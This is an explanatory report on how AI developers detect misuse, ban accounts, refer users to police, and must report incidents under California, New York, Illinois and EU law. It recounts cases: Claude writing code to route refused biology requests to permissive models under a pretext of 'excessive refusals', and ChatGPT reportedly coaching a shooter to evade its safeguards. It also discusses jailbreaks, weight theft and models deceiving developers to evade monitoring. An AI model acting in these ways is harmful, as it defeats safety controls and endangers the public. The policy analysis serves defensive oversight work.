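In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. The virus causes fever and severe pain and has no licensed treatment. Anthropic describes the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report (a developer's public account of misuse it has found). The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but staff still opened an investigation because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

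The request had come through a platform that gave language model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It routed their traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. The platform's developers did their own programming with accounts that came from unauthorized resellers or had invented identities. They had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model any request Claude would refuse.

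Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and their customers could still reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude wrote much of the code that redirected biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

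Investigators can rarely establish intent from the science alone, since the same experiment may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. It relied heavily on circumstances such as the military institute and the scientists' efforts to hide. Hiding is fairly weak evidence, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to conceal their location to use Claude, whatever the research is for.

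In another case from May 2026, a researcher had spent several weeks planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. All of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that the models had given mainly clerical help. That is somewhat reassuring, but the company was assessing its own product, and the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with the models.

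Linking accounts can show that a seemingly harmless one belongs to a group misusing the service. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of freelancers, probably based in Russia, who began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer looking at them separately would have found nothing wrong. A single account can also serve many unrelated customers. One that drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen of them. Banning it cut off all of them, whatever each had been doing.

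A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. From this evidence, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. Reuters (2026) describes another case from the same OpenAI threat report, in which a cluster of accounts ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI thought the service probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month.

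Google can also see attacks from the victims' side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, as well as on Gemini. In May, Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker does not know about) that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google said that its discovery may have prevented this. A developer that sees only its own chat logs would be unlikely to notice an exploit built with another company's model.

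Companies choose which cases to publish, so threat reports are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic describes its own examples as notable and novel, not typical. Some developers publish less. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no misuse reports on Meta's frontier models and no statement from xAI on whether it would publish any.

### Bans, appeals and reports to authorities

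Anthropic (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its possible responses, and publishes half-yearly counts of bans on its Transparency Hub. The numbers have grown very quickly since Anthropic's previous update:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
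| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's latest figure is about 63,000 bans a day, so nearly all of them must have been automated. They include bans for breaking any of the company's terms, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and many were probably of accounts created in bulk, whose owners wouldn't bother to contest a ban. By contrast, when Anthropic studied cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it had enough detail to thoroughly assess 832 banned accounts.

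The company reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. About one appeal in ten succeeded, three times the earlier rate. The increase could mean that bans had become less accurate or that reviewers had become more generous. The success rate can't be applied to all bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal.

Anthropic has also begun asking some users to verify their identity. Since July 8, the company has been able to request photo ID and a selfie when it suspects abuse or an underage user, according to the blog post *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026). This should make it harder, though not impossible, for banned users to return. One criminal group in Anthropic's threat report sent people to copies of other companies' identity-check pages, let them complete the real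 check, and took over the verified session.

A ban also cannot undo work that the user has finished. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. By the time of the ban, it was running on the customer's own computers with a local AI model, and losing Claude did not affect it.

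Most reports that companies send to authorities concern child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse that passes them to police. About 84% involved files whose digital fingerprint matched known material, which leaves little to judge about intent. OpenAI sent 126,597 over the same period, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI says several reports can concern one user or file, so these totals are not counts of offenders.

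The companies also count government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for content such as chats, 620 for other account data, and 28 emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, while Anthropic received two content requests and no emergency requests. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives no figure for police referrals, in which the company itself decides to tell the police about a user.

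### Sharing with other companies

A banned user can move to a competitor, so developers have reason to warn one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 that gives them one way to do so. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives examples of the flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities that members can share information about. Flaws include jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). Information about threats can include who might be behind an attack on a model and the technical signs of an attack. Dangerous capabilities include those related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously.

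The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, through a confidential system designed to comply with competition law. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The update gives no number of exchanges and no example of a warning that had stopped someone, so outsiders cannot tell how much the sharing achieves.

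The three categories cover attacks on models better than they cover dangerous customers. A jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions counts as a flaw, but a person who tells a chatbot about plans to shoot classmates, without attacking the model, does not clearly fit any category. Anthropic did tell other AI companies about the chikungunya platform, but does not say in its account whether it did so through the Forum.

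Companies can also brief governments informally about new threats. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. If a user may be about to hurt someone, though, the company needs to reach the police quickly.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

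O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a February 26 letter to Canadian ministers how the company had handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and the company sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account, but based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes OpenAI as saying the account was originally flagged for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities".

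Edelson, a law firm known for suing technology companies, retells a *Wall Street Journal* report in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. According to its account, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson also quotes the company's threshold at the time, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary described the human review without mentioning any disagreement.

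The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. Before then, the police had not known about OpenAI's concerns. When they released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and reported that too. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it had missed her.

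Part of the problem was that the rule covered only "imminent" danger. The attack came eight months after the review, so reviewers who saw no imminent danger in June 2025 may have applied the rule correctly. Such a rule will miss people who are still months away from acting, when the police would have the most time to help.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago", before the shooting, with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Reviewers can now recognize a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She did not say whether the company had reviewed accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have alerted the police to this account before February.

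In the same letter, the company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. It said it would work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria.

This did not satisfy British Columbia. The province sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the attacker's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province alleges that OpenAI failed to warn the police and never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). More than seven months after the shooting, Sharma was still asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make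 AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

By then the journalist Mark Follman had obtained some of the chats. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported his finding that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as advising "Just be clever about it." If she followed such advice before the June review, the reviewers may have seen a milder version of her plans. In that case, a lower threshold for referral would have solved only part of the problem.

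### When to call the police

Other companies' published standards also focus on death and serious injury. Anthropic says it may disclose data in response to an emergency request if it believes this is necessary to prevent an emergency involving either. Since July 2026, according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts*, the company can also share information from personal accounts on a "good faith belief", without a court order. Google's general policy on government requests has long allowed disclosure to prevent death or serious physical harm, and Meta's has used a similar standard of imminent risk. These rules allow a company to disclose information but don't require it to, even when a case meets the standard.

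Any threshold for reporting users to the police will miss some who go on to attack and include some who were never going to hurt anyone. Lowering it reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and five of the users are really planning attacks. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 20 accounts, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, they refer 200, including four. The looser rule catches two more people planning attacks and exposes 178 more harmless people to a police inquiry.

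Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is and how often the police can act on a warning. Let p be the probability that a user is planning an attack, q the probability that a referral would prevent it, and K the number of wrongful inquiries that would be as bad as one attack. A referral does more good than harm if:

p × q × K > 1 − p

The extra 180 accounts include two attackers, so p averages about 1.1%. If K is 100 and the police always succeed, referral is worthwhile above about 1%, so the looser rule is barely worthwhile. If the police prevent only one attack in five, the cutoff rises to 4.8% and the looser rule isn't worthwhile. But many people would think a school shooting far worse than 100 mistaken police visits. If K is 1,000, the cutoff falls to 0.5% even at that success rate.

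The police may also know things the company does not, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. This is a good argument for a lower referral threshold, because a referral that looks weak to OpenAI may look more serious to a local officer who has that information. If a developer bans a user without a referral, the person may open another account or switch to a model that nobody monitors, and the developer can then no longer monitor someone it already considered dangerous.

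Reporting users to the police also has risks, because many people who write about violence are novelists, are angry, or are describing something that happened to them. A police visit can go badly wrong if officers expect an attacker and find someone in a mental health crisis. In some countries, telling the police about a user could expose that person to persecution. Many weak referrals could also make the serious ones harder to find.

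Companies have made this kind of mistake even with seemingly clear evidence. In 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google had flagged photos a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. It is much harder to judge someone's plans from a chat than to judge a photo.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could call the police. Some of them might have calmed down or accepted a helpline number if they had kept talking, so a lower threshold for reporting users could prevent some attacks and make others more likely. This effect is plausible, but its size is hard to measure because there is no record of the conversations people avoided.

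The case for a lower threshold is strongest for accounts that human reviewers already consider serious enough to discuss at length, as they did with the June 2025 account. Referring more of these accounts to the police would expose far fewer harmless people than referring more of those flagged by automated systems, and reviewers could still judge each case individually.

### Limits in American law

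The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. An exception allows disclosure to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it without delay. OpenAI (2026) uses nearly the same test in its policy on government data requests. Congress wrote the Act with email and data storage in mind, and it is not clear how far it covers conversations with a chatbot. If it does cover them, a company that handed over chats without such an emergency would need another legal basis, such as the user's consent.

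The Act's definition of government bodies also covers only American ones. A company that wanted to send chats to the RCMP might therefore have to go through an American agency or rely on consent. Direct contacts with Canadian police would save time but would not solve this problem.

Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to companies' freedom not to report misuse. Federal law requires them to report apparent cases to NCMEC once they know of them, but does not require them to search for such material. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities* reproduces an Anthropic rule that also covers AI-generated images and attempts to coerce or entice a minor into sexual activity.

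Congress had a constitutional reason to separate reporting from searching. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal agents did not need a warrant to re-examine what employees of a delivery company had already found in a damaged package. By the same reasoning, if a developer monitors chats for its own purposes and passes some to the police, they generally don't need a warrant to read what its staff have already read.

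If the government requires a company to conduct searches, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules, including tests that the rules authorized but did not require. A law ordering AI developers to scan every chat for violent plans would invite the same challenge. If the challenge succeeded, judges could exclude the chats as evidence, and prosecutors might lose cases against people who had planned attacks. A law requiring companies to report only what they had already found would be legally safer, though it might tempt some companies to look less carefully.

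Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant to read what a company reports. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that a police officer violated the Fourth Amendment by opening four email attachments without a warrant. Google's software had matched the attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. Other appeals courts have been more permissive about similar searches. The same problem could arise with alerts from a system such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which prevents OpenAI's staff from reading the conversation. Police who receive such an alert might need a warrant to read the chat, with only the software's alert to justify one.

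## Which events count as reportable

A developer notifies a government about something that has already happened, whereas it refers a user to the police because of what that person might do. Whether it must notify the government depends on how the law defines an incident. California, New York and Illinois share a narrow definition, under which a developer usually has nothing to report until somebody has been injured or killed. The EU's definition is considerably wider.

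### California's four categories

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents, and an event qualifies if it fits one of four categories:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
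2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

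- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious events. Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and direct the model, step by step, to shut down factories, costing $3 billion. The theft does not qualify because nobody is injured. The loss is large enough for a catastrophic risk, but the cyberattack does not qualify either, because people supervised it and the model did not evade anyone's control. The developer would probably have no duty to report either one.

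The law also excludes risks from information that people could get in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. After a chemical attack, a developer might argue that the attacker could have found the same instructions in a textbook. That claim would be hard to settle, because much of the relevant science is public but scattered, and a model may help mainly by putting it together.

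Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The developer still has to judge whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and two honest companies could easily disagree about the same transcript. Deceiving a customer doesn't count unless the model was also trying to get around its developer's controls.

An earlier version of the bill covered more events. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, sets out the earlier definitions. Any theft of model weights was reportable, even if it led to no injury. Loss of control counted if it damaged property, and deception counted whether or not it added risk. The dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack, so the attack on the factories would not have been excluded just because humans directed it. Legislators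 later lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50 but narrowed the definition in most other respects.

Part of the wider wording remains in the Act's whistleblower provisions, under which a theft of weights that leads only to property loss is also a critical safety incident. However, those provisions use the term to identify which employees the law protects, so the wording does not add to what a company must report.

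### New York and Illinois

New York started with a much wider definition. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to report four kinds of "safety incident" even if they had caused no harm. These were a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use. The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages.

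According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed this version in December 2025 but negotiated a replacement, which became law in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's four categories and its definition of catastrophic risk, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses the four categories. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the final law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states.

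In practice, the definition's effect differs between states mainly in when the duty to report begins. In California, it begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, while in New York and Illinois the developer only has to learn facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If investigators have good but incomplete evidence that a stolen model helped someone cause an injury, a developer could more easily justify waiting to report in California than in the other two states.

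The states also differ in how they might revise the definition. New York's and Illinois's agencies must regularly report on incidents and recommend any changes to their laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but SB 53 does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Serious incidents in the EU

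The AI Act places its reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belong to this class, so the threshold is a tenth of California's. Under the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

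- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough, and the property loss does not have to reach a fixed amount. It also doesn't matter whether the model acted alone or a person directed it, as long as the model's involvement led to the harm.

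This list omits the theft of model weights, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights by an outsider or by the model itself. The Commission reasons that such breaches may affect a provider's separate duties to reduce systemic risks and keep its models secure.

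The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that did not report stolen weights could argue that the Commission had added a category that lawmakers left out. That argument would be risky, because the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Signatories of the Code of Practice have less room to argue, because they have agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches. They must also report when they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to a listed harm or breach. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorized access to weights in secure storage, even if the intruder does not copy them.

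The fundamental rights category could produce a very large number of reports. A model that gives slightly worse career advice to women, for example, might contribute to discrimination in thousands of conversations. To limit the number of reports, draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) would require them only for infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The draft would judge harm to property by its economic impact, its permanence and the property's cultural significance. The guidance is for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes general-purpose models, but it is still a useful hint about how the Commission may read the same words when they apply to a model.

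### Five invented events

The table below applies the California and EU definitions to five events. We assume that the model is large enough for both laws to cover it, that its developer offers it in the EU, and that any harm occurs there.

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak yields weapon instructions, but no attack follows | No | Probably not |
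| Someone steals model weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| An agent enters an outside server and takes no personal data | Usually not | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| A fraud ring uses a model to steal $20 million | No | Probably |
| An AI-assisted attack kills people | Depends on the attack and the death toll | Yes, if the model's involvement led to a death |

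The jailbreak creates a danger but has not yet caused harm. The model has given the kind of help that California lists under catastrophic risk, but the risk has not materialized. The jailbreak does not meet the EU's criteria for death or damage, because neither has occurred. A provider could treat it as a cybersecurity breach, since someone defeated a protection, but the Commission's examples are cyberattacks and stolen weights, so the jailbreak fits that category poorly. If the user later builds the weapon and kills someone, the EU will require a report, but it will come too late to prevent that attack.

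In California, the theft of model weights is reportable only if it results in an injury or death. The developer may never learn of that harm, because thieves can run the model on their own computers. The Commission's approach avoids this problem by making the theft itself reportable.

When an agent enters an outside server, its developer has lost control of it in the everyday sense, but California counts loss of control as reportable only if there is also a death or bodily injury. The event could still qualify as deception if the agent hid its actions to defeat its developer's monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the EU, the event must be "serious" to be reportable, but neither the guidelines nor the Code defines that word for cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which fits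 an attack on the developer better than an attack by its model. The Code more clearly covers an attack by the model, because it includes serious breaches that the model's involvement led to. If the agent had copied personal data, the provider would also have had to consider whether this infringed people's data protection rights.

The fraud fails California's test both because the $20 million loss is only 2% of the threshold and because people ran the scheme. Sixty similar frauds would cost $1.2 billion and still not qualify, because the harm must come from a single incident. The July 2025 version of the bill would also have counted a "scheme, or course of conduct". In the EU, $20 million is probably serious harm to property, so the harder question is whether the model led to the loss. The case for reporting is strong if the model wrote thousands of personalized messages to the victims, and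 weak if it only translated an invoice.

Whether the fatal attack must be reported in California depends on how the people died. If a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people, the developer must report it, unless the exception for public information applies. If the model itself is out of control, one death is enough. A shooting that kills eight people, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting did, would be far below the threshold of 50 and fall outside the definition, however much a chatbot had helped plan it. The EU threshold is one death, although the provider still has to decide whether its model's involvement led to it.

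These answers could change if the developer used the model only internally. California's law clearly covers such models, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one. In the EU, Recital 115 in the AI Act's preamble mentions serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and the European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that a model it never offered in the EU was never subject to the reporting duty. This matters because companies may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all.

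### Jailbreaks and near misses

Developers can therefore discover many dangerous events that they have no legal duty to report. None of these laws makes a universal jailbreak for weapons questions reportable in itself, even if it works on every model a company sells. They also don't require developers to report a failure of the weapons filter that causes no harm.

Signatories of the Code of Practice have to include near misses in a report when they can reasonably assume a connection to a serious incident. For example, if a provider's filter failed five times without consequence, the provider would have to mention those failures only if a sixth contributed to a death.

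In California, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents that involve models below the 10²⁶ threshold. Illinois's bill has a similar clause, but New York's amended law does not. California's clause extends the definition of a reportable incident to weaker models, but not to less harmful events. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in all three states, but they would rarely know about a near miss inside a company.

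A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss in California may also have less legal protection against public disclosure. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. A near miss is by definition not such an incident, so the exemption may not apply. Other exemptions might protect a written report, but a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise the company to telephone instead, or to say nothing.

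California may learn of some near misses another way. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If an agent escaped from a test and did no damage, a careful assessment would probably mention it. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so the state may learn that the developer considers the risk manageable without learning what the agent did.

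### How wide the definition should be

One reason the California Legislature gave for requiring reports was to alert public authorities promptly to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A definition limited mostly to events that have already caused death or injury serves this purpose poorly, because the first report of a new danger may arrive after the first disaster.

Near misses can provide much more information than disasters because they are usually more common. Suppose a certain kind of filter failure has a 1% chance of leading to serious harm each time it occurs. The chance that 50 such failures all pass without serious harm is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a government that receives reports only of serious harm would probably have heard nothing. If ten companies had five of these failures each, every company might miss the pattern, but an agency that received all their reports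 could notice it.

Since the 1970s, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report in time. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons with the industry. Unlike pilots, AI developers compete with one another, and a useful description of a jailbreak can also help an attacker. A similar system for AI would have to keep more of its reports secret, so fewer people could learn from them.

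The first argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could produce more reports than a government can assess. If ten developers each found 300 serious jailbreaks a year, and a government expert needed 15 hours to assess each one, the work would take 45,000 hours, or about 28 full-time staff. Many of the reports would describe small variations on the same trick. An agency with five experts would have to leave most of them unread, perhaps including an important one. The companies would also have to write the reports, often using the same people who should be fixing the problem.

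New York's original definition shows how hard this is to avoid. AI agents constantly take steps that no user specifically requested, and every banned account is arguably a case of unauthorized use. Developers would have relied on the phrase "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" to decide which of these events to report, and a company might have reported thousands or none depending on how cautious it was.

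Still, volume is a weak argument against reporting stolen weights or breakouts, which are rare enough for a small agency to study individually. By the time either has injured someone, the best opportunity to respond has probably passed. California could add both to its definition and get far fewer reports than it might from adding jailbreaks.

### Tiered schemes

A government can require reports of some events and make reports of others voluntary. The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity rules for organizations such as hospitals and power companies, requires them to report significant incidents and lets them choose whether to report near misses. An incident can count as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so.

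The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a similar distinction for AI in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The jailbreak in the table would probably be a hazard, and so would the stolen weights. The OECD also separates serious incidents and hazards from lesser ones, so an agency could ask for a full report on a serious hazard and only a brief record of a minor one.

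The OECD's common reporting framework followed in 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an event, including the kind of harm, its severity and the AI system involved, but only some are mandatory. The framework does not oblige any company to report. It mainly helps agencies in different countries compare events, if they all record them in the same way. The European Commission wrote in its draft guidance that the AI Act's incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". Alignment will not make near misses reportable, because the Act's definition still requires a harm or, on the Commission's reading, a serious cybersecurity breach.

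For the five invented events, a tiered law might require a full report on the deaths and the $20 million fraud. It could require a short confidential notice about the stolen weights, the agent's intrusion and any jailbreak that reliably produced weapon instructions. Developers could report less serious jailbreaks as totals in a periodic summary. The agency would then hear about the most dangerous near misses without reading thousands of similar reports.

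Developers would still decide which tier an event belonged to, and they would have an incentive to choose the lower one. Lawmakers could limit this by using triggers that an outsider can check. Computer logs can show that an agent entered a system without permission or that weights left secure storage, but they are less clear evidence of whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A list of observable triggers would miss some new kinds of danger, so a law would probably also need a general clause for unforeseen events.

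Companies would also need common rules for counting events in their periodic totals. One company might count the 19 connected actions from the UK AI Security Institute's tests as 19 events, and another might count them as one. The first company would then appear to have the worse record despite being more careful.

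## How a notification is made

Developers often have to notify a government while their engineers are still working out what happened. Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday, February 1, 2027, the police call a developer in California. Criminals have used the developer's best model to break into a paint factory's control system, and a machine they tampered with has seriously burned a worker. The police send the developer files from a suspect's computer, which its security team immediately recognizes as the model's weights. The team now knows that the weights were stolen and that the theft led to the worker's injury.

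By that date, California, New York and Illinois will all require developers to report a theft of weights that results in an injury. In this example, the developer comes under all three laws and has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which it would have to report the theft even if no injury resulted.

### Before the first report

The developer should first record when it learned of the incident, because the deadlines run from then. That time can be hard to establish because the reporting rules do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. For example, an engineer might notice a large transfer of data at 02:00 on Sunday and mistake it for a backup, and the company might recognize the incident only later. The engineer probably knew too little at 02:00 for any deadline to start, but an investigator might disagree, so the company should record both times, with the time zone,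 and who knew what at each.

As in this case, the first news of an incident may come from outside the developer. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to the developer or directly to the authorities.

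The next step is to preserve evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the European Commission wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong because, by the time a provider notices an incident, the relevant information is often scattered and parts of it may have disappeared. The developer in the invented case would need to suspend automatic deletion, copy its access logs and note who handled the copies. If a customer had misused the model instead, the developer would also need the conversations, the account details, the exact version of the model and its filter settings at the time.

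Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. Switching off a server prevents further copying, but it also wipes the server's memory, which may contain traces of the intruder's tools. Disconnecting the server from the network is usually a better first step. Signatories of the Code must keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years.

One named person should also have the authority to send the report without waiting for every executive to approve it. In late 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its emergency plan had a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and that it had run at least one live drill in the past year. Starting in 2027, the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to give the state a main contact, who is responsible for receiving its inquiries, and two substitutes. The contact doesn't have to be the person who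 decides whether to report, but officials will know whom to call with an urgent question.

### Where the report goes

The four main channels differ in how much time they allow and how much information they require:

| Channel | Recipient | Usual deadline | First report must contain | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | 15 days from discovering the incident | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, whether it involved internal use of the model | Exempt from the public records law |
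| New York (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | The same four items | Exempt, including copies sent to other agencies |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short and plain description | Exempt |
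| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | Seven items | Covered by the AI Act's confidentiality rules |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the state's requirements. Developers file notifications through a secure online portal, which is under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

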